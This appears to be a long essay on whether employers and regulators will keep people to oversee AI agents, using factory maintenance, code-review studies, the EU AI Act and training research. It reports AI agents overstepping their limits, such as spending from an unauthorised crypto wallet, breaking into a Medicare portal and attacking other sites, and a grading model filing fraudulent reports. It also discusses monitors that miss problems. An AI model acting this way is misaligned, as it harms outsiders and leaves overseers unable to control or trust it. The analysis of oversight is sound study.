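Losing operators does not by itself leave a plant short of candidates for maintenance jobs. The hypothetical plant that cut its operators from 80 to 50 also increased its maintenance workers from 8 to 12. If 7.5% of maintenance workers leave each year, the plant used to have an opening about every 20 months and now has one about every 13. If it always promotes an operator, each operator's yearly chance of promotion more than doubles, from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 55.

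What the operators learn matters more. An operator who sets up machines, clears jams and helps with repairs is already partway to being a technician, while one who only loads parts can do that for ten years without learning why the machine stops. In the valve plants that Bartel and colleagues studied, operators handled more set-ups and needed more technical skill, which probably gave them a better start than working on a line that runs one product for months.

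Welding robots can take over the work that their future operators need to learn from. Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute note that people often need welding experience in a factory before they can run welding robots well. If robots do all the routine welds, beginners have to get that experience in a training shop, at a firm that still welds by hand, or on the few awkward jobs the robots can't do, which are the least suitable for a beginner.

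The risk is probably greater in the United States than in Germany, where young production workers have usually served an apprenticeship. Deng and colleagues suggest that young Americans instead start with simple routine tasks and learn harder ones on the job. They could not test this for the United States, but if it is true, robots that take over simple tasks remove part of how Americans train and leave German training mostly intact.

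Deloitte's 2026 study suggests that AI could make the move from operator to maintenance technician easier and perhaps quicker. A new technician could film an unfamiliar fault, and within minutes the software would recommend what to check. This would be especially useful at night when nobody experienced is on site. The example comes from Deloitte's own specialists, not from a trial, and it doesn't show whether a beginner who follows the software's steps learns to find the next fault without them.

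Employers can also decide to keep the route from operator to technician open, as Volkswagen did at Wolfsburg under pressure from its works council. A plant with no operators doesn't have that choice. It has to get its technicians from a college, a contractor or another factory, so it depends on others to keep training beginners.

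## Whether the factory pattern gives employers reason to keep people overseeing AI

Colleges and works councils can help people learn to look after machines, but somebody then has to employ them. Factories have done so for more than seventy years, mostly without any law that told them to, and their reasons fit into a short argument:

1. Automated systems fail in ways that they cannot fix themselves.
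2. The owner bears the cost of the failure.
3. Somebody notices the failure.
4. A person is the cheapest adequate remedy.
5. So owners keep paying for people.

The argument doesn't require employers to care about safety. A car plant keeps electricians because a stopped line makes no cars.

Evidence from factories supports all four premises fairly well. The documented lights-out plants still need human maintenance, and Tesla and Volkswagen removed machines that failed too often. An hour without production costs the plant money the same day, and anyone on the floor can see that a robot has stopped. Most repairs involve varied, awkward handwork that robots can't yet do cheaply. The conclusion is still modest, because owners may keep paying for only a very few people. The American car industry employed nearly a fifth fewer maintenance workers in 2018 than in 2007, even though the four premises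 remained just as true.

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. Like factory machines, they fail, but it is often less clear who bears the loss and how soon anyone will notice.

### Faults an agent cannot repair

Some AI agent failures resemble a jammed robot because the owner bears the loss, can hardly miss it, and has to fix the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions one such case, in which an agent with access to a user's computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

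Other failures leave nothing broken. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June 2026 in which a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. The model's written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The payment went through and helped to complete the task. A repair routine that looks for crashes would have found none, because the fault was in the model's conclusion about what it was allowed to do.

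Software is much easier to repair than machinery. An agent can read an error message, correct its program and run it again, or restore an earlier copy, while a robot with a torn cable has to wait for an electrician. Agents will probably fix a growing share of their own faults, much as digital controls let fewer operators run more machine tools. But an agent can only correct a fault that it or something else has recognised. When it has misjudged what people want, the correction has to come from a person or a rule a person wrote. The first premise holds for now, as OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

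### Damage to somebody else

The second premise is weaker. It was never completely true even in factories, because a robot that strikes a worker hurts the worker first, which is one reason regulators wrote safety rules for robots. But the most common failure in factories is lost production, and the owner bears that loss.

Several of the failures that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 affected outsiders. One of its agents downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of its agents took over a German wiki and another group attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In June an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Australia's prime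 minister called the direct effects minor, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, still had to confirm the weakness, repair it and investigate overnight, while the break-in did not set back OpenAI's research task.

A company that harms outsiders can later face lawsuits, lost customers or angry governments. OpenAI came under pressure of this kind, and Forlini reports that it responded by strengthening its security, cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extending its monitoring. The company therefore bore part of the consequences, but only because people found out, and it confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. The remedies OpenAI listed were mostly technical controls. An employer can still hire very few people to oversee AI even if it takes a failure seriously and spends a lot to prevent the next one.

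### How long a failure stays hidden

When a production line stops, people know within seconds, but the break-in at the Medicare portal took much longer to discover. The agent broke in early on 19 June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October also came to light months after the event.

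A plausible error can go unnoticed even after the customer receives the work. Deloitte sold the Australian government a A$439,000 report on welfare compliance that cited works which did not exist and misstated a court judgment. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that academics reportedly spotted the errors, and that Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and gave a partial refund. An invented reference looks like a real one until somebody looks it up. The refund shows that a firm that uses AI can end up paying for errors, but here that depended on outsiders who checked the footnotes for free.

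Factory robots and ordinary software can also fail unnoticed. A drifting robot can go on making bad welds. In November 2025, a wrong setting stopped part of OpenAI's system from recording customers' activity, a second fault disrupted the alarm, and the company learned of the problem from a customer the following February. Robots may even make mistakes easier to find. Lynn Wu told Knowledge at Wharton about an American electronics repair facility where robots worked alongside people and made more consistent errors than they did. Once managers could tell the robots' errors from human ones, they discovered that some employees worked fast in the morning, slowed down in the afternoon and crammed in repairs at the end of the day.

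That advantage depends on repetition. An agent may do a different task each time, so one correct answer is weaker evidence about the next than one good weld is about the next weld. A missed error may also make further errors more likely, unlike a bad weld. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders rewarded cheating when OpenAI trained its agents, and a model rewarded for cheating becomes more likely to cheat again.

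Premise three therefore holds for agents only if somebody pays to look for incidents. A stoppage in a factory creates demand for a technician, but an employer who doesn't check its agents' work may never notice that it needs people to oversee them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep records for investigators, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare incident two months later because it had records to search.

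### What a human check is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how these differences affect hiring. Suppose 2% of an agent's finished tasks contain a serious error that costs $5,000. A reviewer spends half an hour on each task, at a cost of $30, and catches half of the errors. The value of the check is

*error rate × share caught × loss = 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50*

An employer who bears the full loss and knows about it should pay for the review. The table changes one assumption at a time.

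| | Value of the check to the employer | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The employer bears the whole loss and sees it | $50 | $30 |
| Half of the loss falls on outsiders | $25 | $30 |
| The employer learns of only 40% of the errors | $20 (as it appears) | $30 |
| An AI reviewer has already caught half of the errors | $25 | $30 |

The employer drops the human check in each of the last three rows. The employer has a reasonable excuse only in the last, where the risk has fallen. In the other two, errors are as frequent and as harmful as before.

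In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu build a much larger model on the same comparison. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, with the cost of verifying the result, which can fall only as far as human time and experience allow. They expect a widening "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand over if people can also afford to verify them. Those that are too expensive to verify form a "runaway risk zone", where companies gain by using unchecked output while other people carry much of the risk.

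Catalini and colleagues think this explains which AI products spread first. People can check a chat reply, a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, but properly checking a long research task may take nearly as long as the task itself.

The model is theoretical and does not measure how fast either cost is changing. The widening gap follows largely from the assumption that human checking cannot speed up much, which may be too pessimistic. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of software developers, 79% used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their own review of it. If such tools cut the half-hour check to 12 minutes, the check would cost $12, and keeping the reviewer would be worthwhile in every row of the table.

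Even if verification is scarce, the people who do it may also not be well paid. Catalini and colleagues expect income to move toward people who can check AI's work and accept liability for it. That should happen where customers or insurers insist on a check, but elsewhere an employer can skip it, just as a plant can leave a technician's post empty instead of raising wages.

### Eight hundred developers and their reviewers

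Software companies are the best place to see what employers choose, because their developers routinely checked each other's work before AI arrived. A developer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

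| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, and the researchers cautiously estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied it by about 1.5. They could not tell how much of the rest came from AI. Developers' changes were larger than before, so the doubling did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces.

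Whether human oversight grew depends on what one counts, as it did in the hypothetical factory. The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before, so for every 100 earlier changes there were now about 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, up from 89, and the number of developers who reviewed code grew by half. By either measure, human oversight expanded. But about 99 changes now went through without human review, up from 11. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without comment.

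Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not become more common relative to new features after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain. Their results come from one company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so they do not show what a typical employer does.

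Review coverage may have declined because the company learned that AI reviewers were good enough, or because its people ran out of time. Overload probably explains a good part of the decline. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, without more rounds of revision, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. *Level Up!* also points to overload. Its interviews suggest that a growing volume of changes pushes teams to use AI for review, and its survey gives no sign that this eliminates the volume problem.

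Human review has also declined in some public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis reweighted contributors, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which sampled popular projects, found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written changes, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting,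 so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody examined.

### AI as the cheaper inspector

These employers found a cheaper remedy without testing whether a person was the best one. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether AI review is adequate, and a fair comparison has to use the human review that companies actually get. An AI reviewer that reads every line may well do better than a tired engineer who clicks "approve".

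Catalini and colleagues object that AI checking AI produces false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of serious errors. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would miss 20% of those, so only 4% would get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, and the employer pays for a second review that catches nothing new. Most real pairs probably fall in between. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but a team of people with different training has more variety than a single model used throughout a company.

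OpenAI's experience supports some of this caution. An automated grader reviewed the work of the agent that took the hospital data and marked some responses incorrect and others correct. In October another OpenAI grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, describes an AI monitor that can halt an agent's conversation when it detects a possible problem. The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. This advice is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling agents that need little supervision.

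In factories, switches and sensors took over much of the work of noticing faults, but people still made the repairs. Plants therefore had to keep workers who understood the machines, and those workers were there when a sensor failed. An AI system could notice a fault in a program, find the cause and rewrite the code. If it did all of that well enough, an employer would have no human repair crew to fall back on and no obvious reason to pay for one. The factory record can't show how that would turn out, because robots have not yet repaired robots at scale.

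Employers will most likely keep people to oversee actions that are expensive, hard to reverse and clearly the employer's own responsibility, and leave routine checking to software. Some oversight jobs would therefore last, but far fewer than one would expect from the amount of AI-written work.

### One person and dozens of agents

Two projects in mathematics show how few people a large team of agents can need. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under a single researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days.

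These spans of control are moderately wider by headcount than those in American and German car making, which had 17 to 25 production workers per supervisor. The contrast with maintenance is greater, because both industries had only about 2.5 robots per maintenance worker.

The mathematicians could manage so many agents because they did not have to read all the work. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, but that is a tiny part of the work. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, verification had become almost free. Few employers have a comparable way to check work. A program can test whether software runs, but not whether a welfare report is fair or whether an agent was authorized to make a payment.

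Without such a checker, the hours that oversight takes determine how many overseers are needed, just as maintenance hours determine the size of a repair crew. Suppose one person oversees 50 agents, and each asks for approval four times a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 2.4 minutes per request. If a careful decision takes five minutes, the job needs slightly more than two people. An employer who keeps one person anyway gets quick approvals, much like the wordless ones at He and colleagues' company. The employer could also have the agents ask half as often, but then more actions would go ahead without approval.

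The number of agents per person can also be a misleading measure of oversight. A factory robot is a fixed machine that costs money when idle, while a manager can start 50 copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by lunch. Canadian managers who gained a few extra staff after robots arrived were still directing people who worked at human speed. Ten fast agents may produce more for one overseer to read than 50 slow ones, so minutes of human attention per decision are a better measure.

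### Duties that the market does not create

Employers have little reason of their own to pay for overseers when outsiders bear the loss from an AI's failures or nobody notices it, but the law can give them a reason. A government can make the owner liable, force the owner to report failures, or require human oversight.

Liability can give the employer a reason to keep the human check. When half of the $5,000 loss fell on outsiders, the check was worth $25 to the employer and cost $30. Now suppose a court makes the employer pay the outsiders' half whenever the error is traced to it. If that happens 40% of the time, the check is worth $35 and the employer keeps it, but at 10% the check is worth only $27.50 and the employer drops it again. Liability therefore works best together with a duty to report errors, which makes them easier to trace.

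After the Medicare breach, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written in the prime minister's department, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It argued that companies have market incentives to develop AI quickly and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government also accepted recommendations to consider new criminal offences, including one for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. None of these measures prescribes how to prevent harm, so companies could respond with more staff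 or better software.

The European Union's AI Act addresses human overseers more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act comes closest to setting a staffing level for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

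The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so employers who expected to need overseers in 2026 have had a reason to wait.

Machinery rules require designers to remove hazards first, then add guards and interlocks, and rely on warnings and training only for the danger that remains. Opening the gate of a welding cell stops the robot whether or not anyone is paying attention. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, keeps this approach and also requires that supervisors be able to receive information from autonomous mobile machines and stop them remotely. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies more on human judgment, because physical guards can't stop a hiring system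 from rejecting the wrong applicant. It therefore faces the problem Bainbridge described, that people are poor at watching for rare errors.

Neither set of rules limits how many machines or decisions one person may cover. If an AI system ranks 1,000 job applicants a day and the employer assigns one trained person with the authority to overrule it, that person has about 29 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day. The law would then protect one job but possibly very little oversight, because the employer could argue that it has complied, and a regulator would have to show that the oversight was not effective.

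Article 14 also leaves gaps. Most coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, so the company with 802 developers would probably have been free to cut human review as it did. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which may exclude the internal OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal. Australia's plan would come closer to covering such a case, but independent checks and incident investigations need people who can carry them out. When the government announced the plan, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

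## Whether enough people will be able to oversee AI

Even if employers or governments paid for every overseer AI needs, those overseers would still need the skills to do the job. The number of overseers needed is fairly easy to estimate, but it is harder to tell how many people will be able to recognise a mistake, because today's experts mostly learned by doing work that AI now does.

### How many is enough

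Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and people check 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 10,000 checks take 833 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day gets through 72 checks, so the company needs about 139 reviewers on duty each day. Because the agents work every day of the year and each reviewer might work 220 days, the company has to employ about 230 people.

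If the agents take ten times as many actions, the company needs ten times as many reviewers or has to check a tenth of the share it checked before. Checking a billion actions a day across the economy at the same rate would take about 230,000 reviewers. A workforce of that size is possible, since more than twice as many people maintain industrial machinery in the United States. But the number of agent actions can grow tenfold much faster than the number of reviewers can.

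What the reviewers achieve also depends on how good they are:

*harmful actions caught = harmful actions × share checked × share recognised*

All the figures in the table are invented, including the rate of seriously harmful actions, which is one in 100,000. In the last two rows, an AI monitor chooses the 1% of actions that people check, and that 1% includes 60% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful actions a day | Share of them checked | Share recognised | Caught |
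|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, expert reviewers | 10 | 1% | 90% | One every 11 days |
| Random checks, weak reviewers | 10 | 1% | 30% | One every 33 days |
| Ten times the actions, same experts | 100 | 0.1% | 90% | One every 11 days |
| Monitor's selection, expert reviewers | 10 | 60% | 90% | 5.4 a day |
| Monitor's selection, weak reviewers | 10 | 60% | 30% | 1.8 a day |

When the agents do ten times as much work, the same experts catch as many harmful actions as before but miss ten times as many. A good monitor helps far more than extra staff could, but the experts never see the 40% of harmful actions it fails to flag.

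More time helps a reviewer who is rushed, but not one who doesn't know enough to judge the work. Someone with no electrical training could study an AI agent's changes to a power grid's safety settings all day and still not know whether the changes were dangerous. A second reviewer without that training would add very little.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

Most people who can judge a program or a contract learned how by writing them in junior jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that fewer young Americans are getting such jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

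They used records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in those jobs for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, or 19% fewer. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

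Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't lose more of those they already employed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people used it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. That is more encouraging for jobs that consist of judging what AI produces.

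Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. When the researchers allowed for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Perhaps something else was hurting young graduates, or perhaps AI mainly affects graduates' jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect. Allowing for higher interest rates, another common explanation, hardly changed the result. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

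The French evidence is similar. In a Banque de France post of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Hiring may therefore have fallen partly because fewer posts became vacant.

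A Statistics Canada study, however, found that AI is not necessarily to blame for young people's difficulty in finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' report on the study adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This conflicts with the other two studies less than it seems to, because they compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and a country can have a weak market for all young workers whether or not AI has an additional effect.

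Even if the number of people entering an occupation fell permanently, a shortage of experts would take a long time to develop. Suppose 19% fewer people enter every year and careers last 40 years. After ten years, the occupation would have about 5% fewer people than it otherwise would. The number with 10 to 20 years' experience would take twenty years to fall by the full 19%. This delay leaves time to respond, but employers could also cut entry-level hiring for a decade before they noticed a lack of senior staff.

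### When junior work no longer pays for training

The number of people able to oversee AI would fall further if firms decided that beginners weren't worth training at all. The factory that trained an electrician and lost her to a rival couldn't recover what it spent on her training. Law firms avoid this problem by charging clients for juniors' work while the juniors learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a first-year associate whose contract reviews a firm can bill at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for her training.

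In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such training stops being worthwhile. AI raises the minimum that a trainee must know to be useful, which makes beginners less valuable. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives firms more to gain from training. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make it collapse.

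A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. A trainee works for nothing but can leave at any time and earn the value of what she already knows. She stays only if the rest of the training is worth waiting for. Suppose she will produce *X* a year once trained, training takes *T* years, and both she and the firm discount the future at a rate *r*. At time *t*, the firm can have taught her enough to produce at most *Xe^(−r(T−t))*, because if she knew more she would leave. The firm keeps what she produces during training, which in present value adds up to

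*X × T × e^(−rT)*

A trainee does little work for the firm if her training is short, but if it is long, she has to start at a low level and produces little in the early years. The best length for the firm is *1/r* years, or four years if *r* is 25%, which means she starts at a level of *X/e*. If AI can already do more than that, the firm has to teach her up to AI's level before she earns it anything, and it then has less left to teach in return for her work.

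Suppose a trained lawyer using AI produces $300 of work an hour and AI alone produces $100. The ratio is 3, and training stays at four years. If AI improves to $150 alone and the lawyer's output rises to $360, the ratio falls to 2.4 and training shrinks to three and a half years, even though the lawyer is more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor, which is what AI produces alone, and the ceiling, which is what a trained worker produces with AI.

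The ratio would be difficult to measure for overseers, because much of their output is the harm they prevent. A company that undervalued this would underestimate the value of training them. The model also assumes that a trainee can pay for her training only with her labour, so it applies less where a licence or a subsidy gives employers another reason to train.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that expertise can decline even if no beginner loses a job. In his model, each beginner learns by working with one expert and becomes as skilled as them. The best experts take on several beginners, which spreads their skill. When machines take over routine tasks, each expert needs fewer beginners, and the rest go to work for weaker experts who previously couldn't afford them.

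In an invented example, eight beginners each become as skilled as the expert who trains them. Four learn from an expert with a skill of 100 and four from an expert with a skill of 80, so the next generation averages 90. Automation then halves the number of beginners each expert needs. The other four find work with two weaker experts, each with a skill of 60, and the average falls to 75. All eight still have jobs, so employment statistics would not show the decline in skill.

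In Ide's model, automation can also lead the best experts to train more beginners, if it saves them enough supervision time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how technology changes who works with whom. His model also leaves out the possibility that beginners learn some of an expert's skill from the AI itself.

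### Losing skills and failing to learn them

Experienced people may lose skills too. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during the examination, and the doctors used it for some patients but not others.

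The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Since the doctors were so experienced, this suggests that the loss of skill in the sewing experiment might not be limited to beginners.

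But the study compares two periods, and other things besides the doctors' skill may have changed between them. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate in the later period was about 25%, below the rate before the system arrived. Lost skill could explain this if the doctors had become much less attentive, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study is a reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it isn't strong enough to show how much skill they lose.

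Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the other group. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is close to what an overseer does.

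Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the work to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or made sure they understood its code, scored 65% or more. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after a single short session, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later or how much they would learn on a job.

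There is good evidence that AI can speed up learning when people design it to teach. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class that used modern teaching methods. Median test scores rose more than twice as much with the tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of 60. The teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow and instructed it to give help one step at a time.

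This is a large effect against a strong alternative. But the study covered two lessons in well-understood physics, with a test immediately afterward. A future overseer needs years of learning and has to handle cases that have no written solution.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a mathematics trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it later did 17% worse on an exam without AI than those who had never had AI help. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no clear difference to exam scores.

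AI can also help people at work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, with the biggest gains among less experienced workers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Their own paper reports that workers kept some of the improvement when the assistant stopped working, which suggests they had learned from it. Customer support is probably easier to learn this way than work that keeps changing, because many of its problems recur and have known answers.

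AI seems able to shorten the early stages of training if the learner still has to do the thinking. But an employer who gives junior staff an ordinary AI assistant and tells them to finish quickly will probably get a result closer to Shen and Tamkin's.

### Whether experts can judge new research

Good training may not be enough if the work is too new for anyone to judge reliably. AI safety research is a useful test case because some plans for keeping AI safe depend on AI doing the research and people deciding which results to trust.

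In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Each researcher spent about six minutes per proposal working alone, then about four more discussing disagreements with a partner, and could revise the scores afterward.

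On first reading, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After discussion, other researchers agreed with a strongly confident researcher's choice 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. No other model did clearly better than chance.

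People are therefore still better than AI at predicting what other experts will prefer. But the 77% applies only to pairs in which one expert saw a clear difference, and would be lower for a typical pair. Nobody carried out the projects to see which ones worked, so even when experts agreed, they may have been wrong.

In the recorded discussions, about a quarter of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work. More time for careful reading, or more training, could fix those. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI behaves or different views of what makes research valuable. More reviewers would reveal these disagreements but couldn't settle them.

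*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar gap in a wider comparison of research proposals. AI judges' rankings matched a human panel's less closely than individual human reviewers' rankings did. Some models gave scores close to the panel's average but still put the proposals in the wrong order. A company that checked only the scores could therefore overestimate how well an AI reviewer was doing.

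Researchers can sometimes avoid relying on judgement by trying both ideas, but this is slow. The 135 AI-written proposals in *TASTE* were modelled on human proposals for projects that would each take one or two people four months. If the AI-written projects were the same size, carrying them all out would take 45 to 90 years of researchers' time. AI agents could do much of that work, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the results.

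### Ways to keep up the supply

One remedy is to reserve some work for people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical study, proposes that firms give juniors some of the tasks that AI can't yet do well and have them work unaided. Senior staff would also do certain tasks without AI, so that the firm keeps those skills. Quality or output falls immediately, while the benefit may take 15 years to arrive. If AI doubles a programmer's output, working one day a week without it reduces that output by 10%.

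There is little evidence from workplaces. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, describes a team that gives newcomers small tasks without explaining how to solve them, then larger ones, and finally asks them to find a problem of their own. This is one engineer's account of one team, but the team's approach resembles the designs that worked in the trials, because the learner has to do the thinking. The sewing experiment suggests that people need a lot of practice, since operators who spent half their working time on manual machines didn't improve much.

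Simulator training is better established. The same interview study cites nuclear power, where American rules require licensed operators to train regularly on simulators for emergencies they almost never meet at work. Operators must also pass an operating test every year, so a plant can't drop the training when money is short. Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell how many the training has prevented.

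Companies could test AI reviewers in a similar way by hiding known errors among the actions they check. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If two of a reviewer's 72 daily checks were planted, the company would have 440 test results for each reviewer after a year, and the tests would take less than 3% of the reviewer's time. The company could then measure the share of errors its reviewers recognise instead of guessing. Reviewers would also get regular practice at finding serious errors. The company would have to change the planted errors as the agents changed, or reviewers would learn to spot the tests.

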